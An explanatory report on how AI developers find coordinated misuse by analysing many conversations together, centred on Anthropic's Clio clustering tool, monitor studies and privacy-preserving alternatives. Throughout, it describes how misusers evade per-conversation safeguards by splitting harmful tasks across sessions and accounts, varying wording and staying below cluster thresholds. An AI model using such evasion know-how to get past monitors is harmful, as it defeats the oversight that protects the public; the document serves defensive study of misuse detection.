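# Finding coordinated misuse of AI by analysing many conversations together

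## Why some misuse cannot be seen in a single conversation

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid uses such as fraud, malware and covert propaganda. Most checks that enforce these rules work on one conversation or request at a time. Some misuse gets past them because no single conversation contains anything wrong. For example, if hundreds of accounts controlled by one person all ask for search-engine keywords, they are probably part of a spam business, even though each request looks like ordinary office work. *Coordinated misuse* is rule-breaking use of an AI system by several accounts under common control or direction. Developers look for it through *aggregate analysis*, the examination of many conversations or accounts together to find patterns that no single one shows.

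Anthropic's tool for this kind of work is Clio, which summarises conversations, groups those with similar summaries into *clusters*, and shows analysts a description of each cluster. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues' *Clio* (2024) gave the first full account of it. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 note on the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Evidence about actual operations comes mostly from *threat intelligence reports*, in which a developer gives its own account of misuse it investigated and stopped. A recent one, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel, so they don't show what misuse usually looks like.

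### How developers check a conversation

The model itself is the first safeguard, because it is trained to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malicious code. Developers also use *classifiers*, which are models that score a request, reply or conversation for a predefined kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at the same time during a conversation, each checking for one type of violation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists similar automated checks, along with reports from users and outsiders and human review of flagged material.

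Human reviewers have a wider view than a classifier. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, they weigh flagged activity against the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. But they can review a case only after something brings it to their attention. User reports rarely do this for coordinated misuse, because the only person in a private conversation with a model is the user, who won't report their own misuse.

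Single-conversation checks can still be strong against questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break one such system. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably draws out detailed answers to every target question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This result has little bearing on misuse that relies on questions whose answers are harmless on their own.

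*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier reduces each exchange to a number. A developer can then count how often an account scores high, but an account with a thousand low scores would not stand out in that count. The paper gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The same click could be part of testing the site or of running a click farm that cheats advertisers.

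### Three ways past the check

*Repetition* is the simplest case. Suppose one man opens 300 accounts under false names and has each of them ask for forty keywords about garden furniture. The developer would gladly give any of the answers to a furniture shop. The *account pool*, a large set of accounts through which one operator spreads his traffic, is what breaks the rules, and it can't be seen from any single account. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, made the same point about a real spam network that Clio had exposed. "Generating keywords for your blog? That's fine," he told Platformer in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, and it became a problem only across "tons of accounts".

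*Division* means splitting up a task that the model would refuse as a whole. A burglar might ask in one conversation when office cleaners usually work, in another how a certain alarm behaves in a power cut, and in a third what it costs to hire a van. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the general form, in which an operator splits a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together suffice for *h*, though no single *q*ᵢ does.

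Two experiments from 2026 suggest that splitting a harmful task into parts helps an attacker, especially when each part goes into a separate conversation. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models two harmful tasks in three forms: everything in one request, one part after another in a single conversation, and each part in a fresh session. They counted a run as a success when the combined results made up at least half of the harmful product. The success rate was 18.7% for single requests, 26% for tasks split within one conversation, and 37.4% for tasks split across sessions. Refusals made up a shrinking share of the failures across the three forms. For two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

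The other experiment shows that a divided task is quite recognisable as long as its parts stay in one conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary monitor, a model that judges whether the text it is given is part of an attack, on cybersecurity tasks. When the parts of a task followed one another in one conversation, the monitor caught nearly every attempt at modest false-alarm rates. When a coordinating program scattered the parts over separate conversations, the monitor caught about 20%. There are signs of the same effect outside the laboratory. Anthropic describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten, and admits that its safeguards did less well once he split the work across later, smaller sessions.

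In the last of these cases, the deception happens outside the conversation. Suppose someone has a model write cheerful letters in the voice of a retired nurse, then sends them to widowers with a stranger's photograph. The conversation contains only character writing, and the deception begins when a widower receives a letter. A real network of dating apps worked this way, and its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service. Influence operations, deceptive efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, often work this way too. For example, writing a hundred short posts in favour of an electricity tariff is legitimate copywriting unless someone publishes them under the names of a hundred invented citizens.

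This last way is the hardest of the three for a developer to deal with, because analysing more conversations may not supply the missing fact. Tamkin and colleagues list it among the fundamental limits of their tool, which analyses what people type to Claude but not what they do with the answers.

### Three levels of aggregation

The narrowest kind of aggregate analysis combines the sessions of one account. Sumers and colleagues have a model summarise each exchange briefly, then give hundreds of these summaries to a model at once and ask for a report on the whole account, with references to typical exchanges that a human reviewer can look up. This can reveal a task split across several conversations in one account, or a click farm run from a single account. It can also show that flagged activity was harmless. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how a classifier for nuclear weapons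 flagged conversations about the news during a period of tension in the Middle East, and how reading those conversations together showed that they were harmless.

Isak and Dressman's detector, also called Magnet, does something similar with a checklist. Experts draw up a list of the components that various attacks need. Each session then becomes a row of ones and zeros, *v*, with a one for every component that the session actually produced, and the software merges the rows with a logical OR:

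*inventory* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

Once a component has entered the inventory, it stays there. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adding innocent sessions to his history, though they would lower his score if the detector used an average. The detector raises a flag when the inventory covers a set fraction of the components of any listed attack. The design is neat but has two obvious gaps. Somebody must have thought of the attack beforehand and listed it, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker keeps to one user ID.

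Analysing an account's conversations together sometimes also reveals a deception that takes place outside them, if the operator is careless enough to discuss it. One Russian buyer of restricted goods sent Claude requests for quotes and supplier searches that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". He also used Claude to write briefings for his director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

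Comparing accounts exposes repetition, since 300 furniture shops with the same odd phrasing stand out when viewed together. It also gives investigators a *behavioural signature*, a recurring combination of actions by which they can recognise an operator who has changed accounts. It is less reliable when an attacker splits a task into fragments. The system that Brown and colleagues built compares each new request with earlier ones of similar meaning from other accounts, and a second model reads the collection once enough weak evidence of misuse has accumulated. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, it caught 65.8% of attacks, against 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same rate of false alarms. Brown and colleagues found that this advantage narrows as the proportion of harmless traffic grows, and attacks surely make up far less than one in a hundred requests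 on a commercial service. The method also needs the fragments to resemble one another, which a patient attacker can try to prevent. When the deception happens outside the conversation, comparing accounts can reveal thousands of similar personas but not what their readers believe.

Somebody else often has that knowledge, which is the case for aggregation *across companies*. Anthropic notes that an AI developer may see propaganda while it is being written but loses sight of it once it is published, whereas a social media platform usually sees it only once it is circulating. Similarly, when an operator divides a task between models from different developers, no one company has all the parts. As far as the published reports show, companies don't pool the conversations themselves. Anthropic describes sharing indicators with other firms, such as web domains and account names. Sometimes a tip is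 enough. After OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic investigated and found a producer of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

### Why testing does not settle the matter, and why time counts

Developers test a model extensively before release by asking it forbidden questions, hiring people to attack it, and measuring how much it could help with dangerous work. As Tamkin and colleagues observe, these tests can only look for problems that someone has thought of. Coordinated misuse is harder still to catch, because the tests check the model's answers and the fault is not in the answers. A model that supplies good keywords for garden furniture passes, and a test could fail it only by requiring it to refuse real furniture shops too. The request is abusive because of who is asking, through how many accounts, and for what purpose, and those facts don't exist until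 somebody abuses the service after release.

Testing can still predict the general kind of abuse. Before Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, its evaluations indicated that the feature could help people produce and spread spam, so Anthropic prepared new detection methods before the launch. Brown and colleagues demonstrated a class of attack in simulated traffic. But a developer cannot learn from such work whether a particular operator is currently exploiting the weakness.

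When a classifier misses a coordinated operation, the conversations are recorded as harmless. The measured error rate does not rise, and engineers get no examples for training a better classifier. Anyone else who finds the gap can use it until it is fixed. People who build safeguards therefore depend on information from the live service, and they need it promptly.

Detecting misuse late may also be useless to the victims. Pramod and colleagues make this argument about single conversations between a user and an AI agent, noting that stolen data cannot be recalled. They define a *harm window*, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal, and they give a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls inside that window. For divided tasks, the window had a median length of ten messages. All 17 monitor set-ups they tried were poor at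 raising their first alarm within it, including some that looked excellent by the usual measure, which counts an alarm at any point as a success. An operation that runs through hundreds of accounts for weeks also has a harm window, but no published benchmark measures it.

One question to ask about every case a developer publishes is what first revealed the operation. Reports often describe a finished investigation in which analysts have linked dozens of accounts, but the linking may have come after the discovery. In May 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a single request for help with a grant application on making a virus more dangerous. The inquiry that followed uncovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models. Investigators may then have used aggregate analysis to map the platform.

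*Detection delay* is the time from an operation's first use of a model to the developer's first recognition of the operation. *Feedback time* starts at the same point but runs until the developer has changed a safeguard. The distinction matters because a ban alone may achieve little, as the people behind that platform were back within days.

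## How millions of conversations are turned into readable groups

Before investigators can recognise an operation, they have to notice that its conversations resemble one another. They cannot read every conversation, since people were already sending Claude millions of messages a day in 2024. Clio first sorts the conversations into clusters, so an analyst can look through a few thousand cluster titles instead. Anthropic's researchers use Clio to study how people use Claude. The company's safety staff use it to look for abuse, with some of the privacy protections switched off.

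### From a conversation to a list of numbers

A run starts with a sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe picking conversations at random, or picking Claude's replies at random and keeping the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations. To study only one subject, analysts can first have a small model screen the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, the question was whether a conversation had anything to do with US politics or voting, "even if only loosely".

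Clio then extracts *facets*, or attributes of each conversation. Ordinary code can count the turns, but to identify the language or the user's request, a model has to read the conversation and answer a question about it. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. To summarise a request, it had to complete the phrase "The user's overall request for the assistant is to" in at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and all other proper nouns. It also had to assume neither good nor bad faith and be specific about harmful content. Another facet is a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is.

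Clio groups conversations by whatever the model is asked to describe about each one, such as its topic or the user's way of writing prompts. Grouping by prompt style could bring together accounts run by the same operator even when their conversations cover different topics.

Next, another model, trained to give similar vectors to texts of similar meaning, turns each summary into a *vector*, here a list of 768 numbers. "Write a testimonial for a hearing-aid shop" and "compose praise from a satisfied customer of an audiologist" have almost no words in common, but their vectors should lie close together. This is an advantage over searching for repeated text, which would have missed some of the spam and resale networks that Anthropic found with Clio because they had varied their wording.

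### Grouping the vectors

To form clusters, Clio uses *k-means*, a standard method that divides a set of vectors into *k* groups. It looks for the division that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*J* = Σⱼ Σ_{x in Cⱼ} ‖*x* − *μ*ⱼ‖²

Here *C*ⱼ is the *j*-th cluster and *μ*ⱼ is its centre, the average of the vectors in it. *J* is the sum of the squared distances from each vector to its cluster's centre. The usual procedure starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns every vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

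Suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and four conversations had to be divided into two clusters. *A* and *B* are requests for hearing-aid testimonials, at (0, 0) and (0, 2). *C* and *D* are questions about programming, at (6, 0) and (6, 2). If the procedure starts with *A* and *C* as its centres, it puts *A* with *B* and *C* with *D*. The centres move to (0, 1) and (6, 1), every vector is 1 away from its centre, and *J* = 4. If it starts with *A* and *B* instead, it puts *A* with *C* and *B* with *D*. The centres move to (3, 0) and (3, 2), every vector is 3 away from its centre, and *J* = 36. No vector is closer to the other centre, so the procedure stops with one testimonial request and one programming question in each cluster. Software usually tries several starting points and keeps the best result, but this doesn't guarantee that it finds the best possible division.

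Real conversations rarely form tidy clumps like these. Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuum, and found that k-means was surprisingly good at dividing it into groups of similar conversations. They adjust *k*, the number of clusters, to the size of the sample and use many thousands in large runs. They don't publish the exact values because a coordinated network can evade Clio if it is too small to form its own cluster, and someone who knew the values could work out how small that is.

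### Titles, levels and a map

A larger model, the 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster, and 50 from just outside to help it identify what is distinctive about the group. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. It is instructed to make titles as specific as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites".

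A thousand titles are still too many to read comfortably, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It turns the titles and descriptions into vectors and collects them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, files every cluster under the category that fits it best, and renames the categories according to what ended up in them. The number of groups shrinks by the same ratio at each level:

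*n*ₗ / *n*ₗ₋₁ = (*n*_top / *n*_base)^{1/(*L*−1)}

With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and *L* = 3 levels, the ratio is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 groups.

The analyst sees the result as a tree or as a map that places similar clusters near each other. She can colour the map by any facet, by how fast clusters are growing or by the scores of a safety classifier. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, an analyst zooms in on "Writing", notices a large cluster called "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search-engine optimisation) and flags it for review. Authorised staff can also open sample conversations from a cluster.

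### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio clustered the conversations without the list of topics, then used the list to assign each cluster to a topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest in Georgian, at 92.7%.

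On a second set, with 18 harmful topics such as drug manufacture, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the invented conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the topics. The drop is still noticeable, and this material matters most to a safety team. The test is also coarse. Filing a conversation under "financial planning" is much easier than keeping eighty conversations by one operator together when thousands of honest users are asking for similar things, and the paper reports no test of this harder task.

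People also checked individual steps by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations about several subjects, where the model left out some requests.

For the privacy audit, a model graded text from 1 to 5 according to how easily it could identify someone. A 3, the lowest passing grade, meant that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. In a sample of 5,000 conversations (a table in the same paper puts the sample at 25,000), about 10% of the raw conversations failed, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see. The grader had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples, but it was a Claude model checking the work of other Claude models, and the paper says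 that the safeguards could all fail on the same text. In *CLIOPATRA*, outside researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) have since shown on a local copy of Clio that its protections can leak private medical facts, though from only 2% of the chats they targeted when the sample contained 100,000 conversations and Claude models did the processing.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, of which $45 pays for Haiku to read the conversations. The estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). AI agents can produce far longer records. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, a run would cost about $2,500 by the same arithmetic, which a large developer could easily afford every day.

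### Research runs and safety runs

In a research run, Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Researchers see groups and numbers and cannot trace them to users.

Safety runs omit both steps because Anthropic can't ban the members of a group if it can't see the group or find out who is in it. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, an Anthropic help page for customers, describes "a different version of Clio" whose results a small number of authorised staff can link back to individual accounts. Safety runs also cover some traffic from customers' own programs, which Anthropic left out of its published research.

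Suppose a man who sells fake testimonials runs eight accounts, and each account asks Claude ten times to write a testimonial from a happy customer of a hearing-aid shop. That makes 80 conversations. Anthropic doesn't publish its thresholds, so this example assumes that a cluster needs at least 50 conversations and 20 accounts. In a research run, the testimonial cluster has enough conversations but too few accounts, so Clio removes it. Clio may instead merge it with other small clusters under a vaguer title, as it did in some research that Anthropic released in 2026. In a safety run, the cluster "Write testimonials for hearing-aid shops" can stay on the map, and an authorised analyst can find out that all 80 conversations came from eight accounts. Research runs have the account threshold because it would also hide a cluster of eight patients discussing the same rare illness.

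The phrase "privacy-preserving" in the title of the Clio paper only partly describes the safety runs. The paper doesn't list the instruction to leave names out of summaries among the protections that safety runs drop. Analysts also start from titles, so they probably open fewer innocent people's conversations than they would by reading at random. But a summary about someone's bankruptcy is no longer anonymous once staff can look up the account it came from. The user's privacy then depends on Anthropic's rules about who may look and on its staff following them.

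The published audits don't show whether that protection is adequate. The 2024 audit graded the wording of summaries and descriptions, and a newer one, by privacy specialists at Imperial College London, explicitly excluded Anthropic's internal use of the tool. "Access-controlled" would describe the safety runs more exactly. Any team that bans accounts has to be able to identify them, so this is not in itself a criticism. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone, and that people review suspicious clusters first.

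### What clustering misses

Clio's clearest weakness is in finding rare events. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so a single request for help with a terrible crime will not stand out, however serious it is. K-means must assign every request to a cluster, and will usually put this one in a large cluster of vaguely similar requests. The same can happen to a small network, especially when the run uses only a sample. If Clio examines one conversation in ten, the sample will include only about eight of the 80 testimonials, and those could easily end up in a general cluster of advertising copy.

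Long conversations cause a related problem, because Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website and apps covered several topics. If an operator hides his real request in a long chat about recipes, Clio may group the conversation with others about cooking.

Clio also can't determine what a user intends, since an honest shopkeeper and a seller of fake testimonials may type the same thing. Anthropic excludes certain customers from the analysis, including trusted organisations whose contracts say it will not retain their data. If someone misused such an organisation's access, Clio would have none of those conversations to cluster.

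A map with no suspicious clusters is therefore weak evidence that there is no misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, because errors in the process or deliberate evasion could hide it.

### What outside researchers found difficult

In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies with the research version. The participants were a group at Stanford University, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations people were giving Claude tasks with serious consequences.

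The results depended heavily on how a question was worded. A badly worded question could produce categories that misrepresented the conversations, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outsiders couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. Instead, they practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, where they could check the answers against the conversations themselves. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories in the real study.

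Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. Asked about each user's attitude to running, Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a problem in every one. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It now recommends that questions include a "nothing notable" option.

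Clio's instructions bias cluster titles slightly towards clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. This makes abuse easier to spot but also makes ordinary behaviour sound worse, so legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Anthropic warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for this kind of research, because they came from questions about a conversation's topic, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings.

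All this applies to the search for misuse too. An alarming title is a reason to look further, but even a large cluster with such a title doesn't show how common the abuse is. Safety staff can open the conversations and check, which is the most direct way to find out that a cluster is wrong. The outside researchers couldn't do this because of the privacy barrier in the research version.

That barrier worked well in the pilot. The Imperial College specialists spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released clusters and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make small networks even less likely to appear in research runs. Widespread misuse can still appear in these runs. Some of the pilot's clusters described violations of Anthropic's rules, and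 the company says it routinely passes such findings to its safety team.

### What a mathematical guarantee costs

Clio's protections rest on models following instructions and on tests of how well they do so. *Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's good behaviour. It adds random noise to a computation so that no single record can noticeably change the published result. Formally, a method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results *E*,

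Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

A small *ε* means strong privacy. If we ignore *δ*, a tiny allowance for failure, an *ε* of 0.04 means that including your conversation can make any result at most 4% more likely. With an *ε* of 5, it can make a result up to 148 times as likely.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a counterpart to Clio built by Google researchers, applies this principle. It groups conversations with a noisy version of k-means and adds noise to the cluster sizes. For each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the software counts them and adds noise to the counts. A model then writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversations, so it has no private details to reveal even if it ignores its instructions.

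The summaries lose detail as a result. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a simplified Clio and measured what share of the topics remained. The totals for *ε* below are the sums of the separate amounts they used for clusters, keywords, sizes and the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total *ε* | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | unlimited | 0.907 |
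| Very low | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 |
| High | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Models used as judges still preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the lost detail, and someone searching for a spam network would notice it.

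The hearing-aid testimonials show why small groups suffer most. One way in which Urania compiles its list of keywords is to take up to five from each conversation and keep only those whose noisy count exceeds a threshold:

*τ* = ⌈(1/*ε*′) · ln((*e*^{ε′} + 2*δ*′ − 1) / ((*e*^{ε′} + 1)*δ*′))⌉, where *ε*′ = *ε*/5 and *δ*′ = *δ*/5

Suppose *δ* is one in a million and a telltale keyword occurs only in the network's 80 conversations. If this step has an *ε* of 1, the threshold is 66, and the keyword passes about 97% of the time. With an *ε* of 0.5, the threshold rises to 125, and the keyword passes about 0.5% of the time. If the keyword passes, a model still has to choose it as one of the 200 keywords that describe everything people talk about.

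Newer methods lose less, but the improvement doesn't help much with small networks. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sharp decline largely to noisy k-means, which can produce an almost random division when *ε* is small. Its method uses no vectors. A model proposes topics from the keywords that pass the threshold, assigns each conversation to one of them, and repeats the process within each topic. As privacy tightens, fewer keywords pass and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. If no keywords pass, the model proposes plausible topics from general knowledge.

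In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness by having a model answer factual questions about a collection of chats from the published results alone. On WildChat, the model got 6–7% of the answers right with Urania's results and 53–63% with those of the team's own system, SHIP. The comparison favours SHIP because it builds a table to suit questions that the analyst supplies in advance. When rare categories fall below the privacy threshold, SHIP has a model suggest likely ones to fill the gaps. This is sensible for a survey of common uses, but it can add only categories the model could think of, and clustering appeals to safety teams because it can find abuse nobody expected.

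Differential privacy already works on real traffic for broad surveys. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They kept the total *ε* to 0.04 or less and still obtained about 800 clusters, including "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and they warn that the noise prevents precise comparisons of some measures, such as prompt length.

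The guarantee in that study covers a single conversation, as it does in Urania generally, so frequent users get weaker protection than the figure indicates. Extending it to everything one user has written is still an open problem, according to Liu and colleagues, and a solution would probably mean losing more detail. Cohen and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle for a safety team, which is that a differentially private system cannot reveal which conversations belong to which topic. It could report that fake testimonials were popular, but investigators would have to go back to the unprotected records to find the accounts used to request them.

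## The search-engine spam network and other groups found by clustering

In December 2024, Anthropic described three groups of accounts that its staff had found through Clio and then banned. These are still the clearest published examples of misuse discovered through clustering, although Tamkin and colleagues give each only two or three sentences. Each time, a cluster looked suspicious, and a small number of authorised staff read conversations and investigated the accounts before Anthropic banned anyone.

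### Keywords from many accounts

The best-documented group is the spam network. Tamkin and colleagues date its discovery to late September 2024, when Clio showed a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords. The requests came from many automated accounts using the free version of Claude, and all concerned the same topic, which Anthropic hasn't named.

No single request broke a rule, so the reviewers had to look at the accounts. According to Platformer, the accounts did almost nothing except ask for keywords, and they all asked in the same odd way. A blogger who wants keywords will probably also want help with other things, such as a letter or a recipe. One account that asks only for keywords could still belong to a blogger, but a large group of them is hard to explain innocently. Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed the whole network.

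Several rules then in force fit this behaviour. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned promoting or facilitating spam, and using automation to create accounts or "engage in spammy behavior". It also banned coordinating malicious activity across accounts, such as opening several accounts to avoid detection or get around the product's safeguards. Its other example, sending identical or similar prompts "that otherwise violate our Usage Policy", can't have applied to harmless keyword requests. Anthropic says only that it removed the accounts for coordinated abuse, so it probably based the decision on the number of accounts and what they were for.

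Miles McCain of the Clio team also complained to Platformer that the spammers were doing this "for free". Each free account has a limited message allowance, so someone who opens a hundred accounts can send a hundred times as many messages, and Anthropic pays for the computing.

### One prompt for sexual role-play

The second cluster contained conversations from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke a rule on its own, because the 2024 policy banned "erotic chats". But Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind, so one of these conversations, reviewed alone, would not usually have led to a ban.

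The shared prompt made the case more serious, since strangers don't independently write the same elaborate instructions. But people do copy such prompts from internet forums, and a popular one could produce a similar cluster with no operator behind it. Anthropic says further investigation showed the accounts were coordinated, but it doesn't say what the evidence was. It removed them for coordinating, not for their content, and the case exactly matches the policy's example of similar prompts that violate other rules.

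### Resold access

In the third case, Clio revealed heavy traffic from several accounts that appeared to violate Anthropic's policies. Investigators found that the account holders were selling access to Claude without permission, and removed their accounts.

The resale case is the weakest of the three as evidence for clustering, because Tamkin and colleagues don't explain what drew attention to these accounts, and a simpler method might have found them. A reseller's customers may be doing nothing wrong in their conversations. They may want a translation or help with a spreadsheet, and some may not know that the seller has no right to sell. If Clio groups conversations by topic, their requests should therefore end up in many different clusters. The reseller's software may have wrapped every message in the same instructions, which would show up when Clio groups conversations by prompt style.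 Or the accounts may have stood out by volume alone, in which case counting messages per account might have worked just as well.

It is also unclear which rule the resale broke. Tamkin and colleagues say that it violated the Usage Policy, but the version in force had no clause about resale. It did forbid giving access to people in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and to people Anthropic had already banned. Both groups are likely customers for a reseller. The paper's heading for the case mentions Anthropic's "terms" as well as its policies, so the customer contract may have prohibited resale. Resellers have since built much larger account pools.

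### Why a text search would have missed them

Several of these groups used formats that would have evaded simple text matching, according to Tamkin and colleagues. Suppose an operator's software builds each keyword request from five phrases and picks each phrase from six alternatives. It can then produce 6⁵ = 7,776 different prompts for the same thing. A filter that looks for exact copies will rarely find one. A search for a telltale phrase will find only the prompts that include it, and somebody has to know the phrase first.

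Clio's summaries discard most of this variation, so nearly all of the 7,776 prompts should end up in the same cluster.

The difference probably mattered in practice. Platformer reports that the spammers worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's usual filters. Anthropic already had a list of keywords that spammers often use, and classifiers trained to recognise spam. It calls such tools "top-down" because somebody decides in advance what they should detect. Careful wording could defeat a keyword list and perhaps a classifier, but it did little to hide requests from a tool that grouped them by what the user was asking for.

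### Islands on the map

Platformer reports that the spam network came to light as a separate "island" on Clio's map. Less common subjects can appear this way, while popular ones tend to run into one another.

The way Clio draws the map helps to explain this. It uses UMAP, a standard method for turning long lists of numbers into positions on a flat picture. UMAP links each conversation to its nearest neighbours, 15 of them in Clio's case, and positions the conversations to keep linked ones close together. Ordinary keyword requests cover thousands of subjects, and their neighbours include requests for slogans, product descriptions and blog posts, which link them to the rest of the map. But if 300 conversations contain nearly the same request about the same obscure subject, each one's 15 nearest neighbours are probably in the same group. Few links then lead out of the group, so UMAP can place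 it on its own.

This matters because the network's cluster may not have had an alarming title. "Generate keywords for garden sheds" would not stand out in a list of several thousand titles, but an island is visible before anyone reads its title. An island is only a sign of unusual similarity, though, and 300 students pasting the same homework question into Claude could form one too.

### The computer-use watch

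Anthropic also planned two periods of closer monitoring for times when it expected new kinds of misuse but couldn't predict which. One began in October 2024, when the company released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards, understand the harms better and take action against some accounts.

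Anthropic restricted the results of this monitoring, including any clusters it found, to a small number of authorised staff and left them out of the paper.

The only specific findings come from a separate system that Anthropic ran on the same feature. It used the method of Sumers and colleagues, which typically summarises one user's activity at a time and so doesn't depend on clustering. They found that Claude regularly refused forbidden tasks. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour they saw was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

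The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically listed. Sumers and colleagues don't say who made these attempts, but they rank marketplace spam as the worst behaviour by real users, so the buyers were probably testers. Anthropic already knew about the risk of spam when it launched the feature. The monitoring may well have found unexpected harm by real users, but Anthropic hasn't published an example.

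### The election watch

The other monitoring effort covered the months before the November 2024 US general election. Clio clustered conversations that a model had identified as political, and the safety team looked through the clusters for new kinds of harm. Many were clearly harmless, such as "Analyze and explain U.S. political system and processes". Others led to further Clio runs, limited reading by staff and, in some cases, account removals.

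Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that fewer than 1% of conversations on Claude's website and apps touched on elections. In about two-thirds of those, people asked Claude to explain or analyse topics such as political systems, policies, current events or voting patterns. A small proportion broke the rules.

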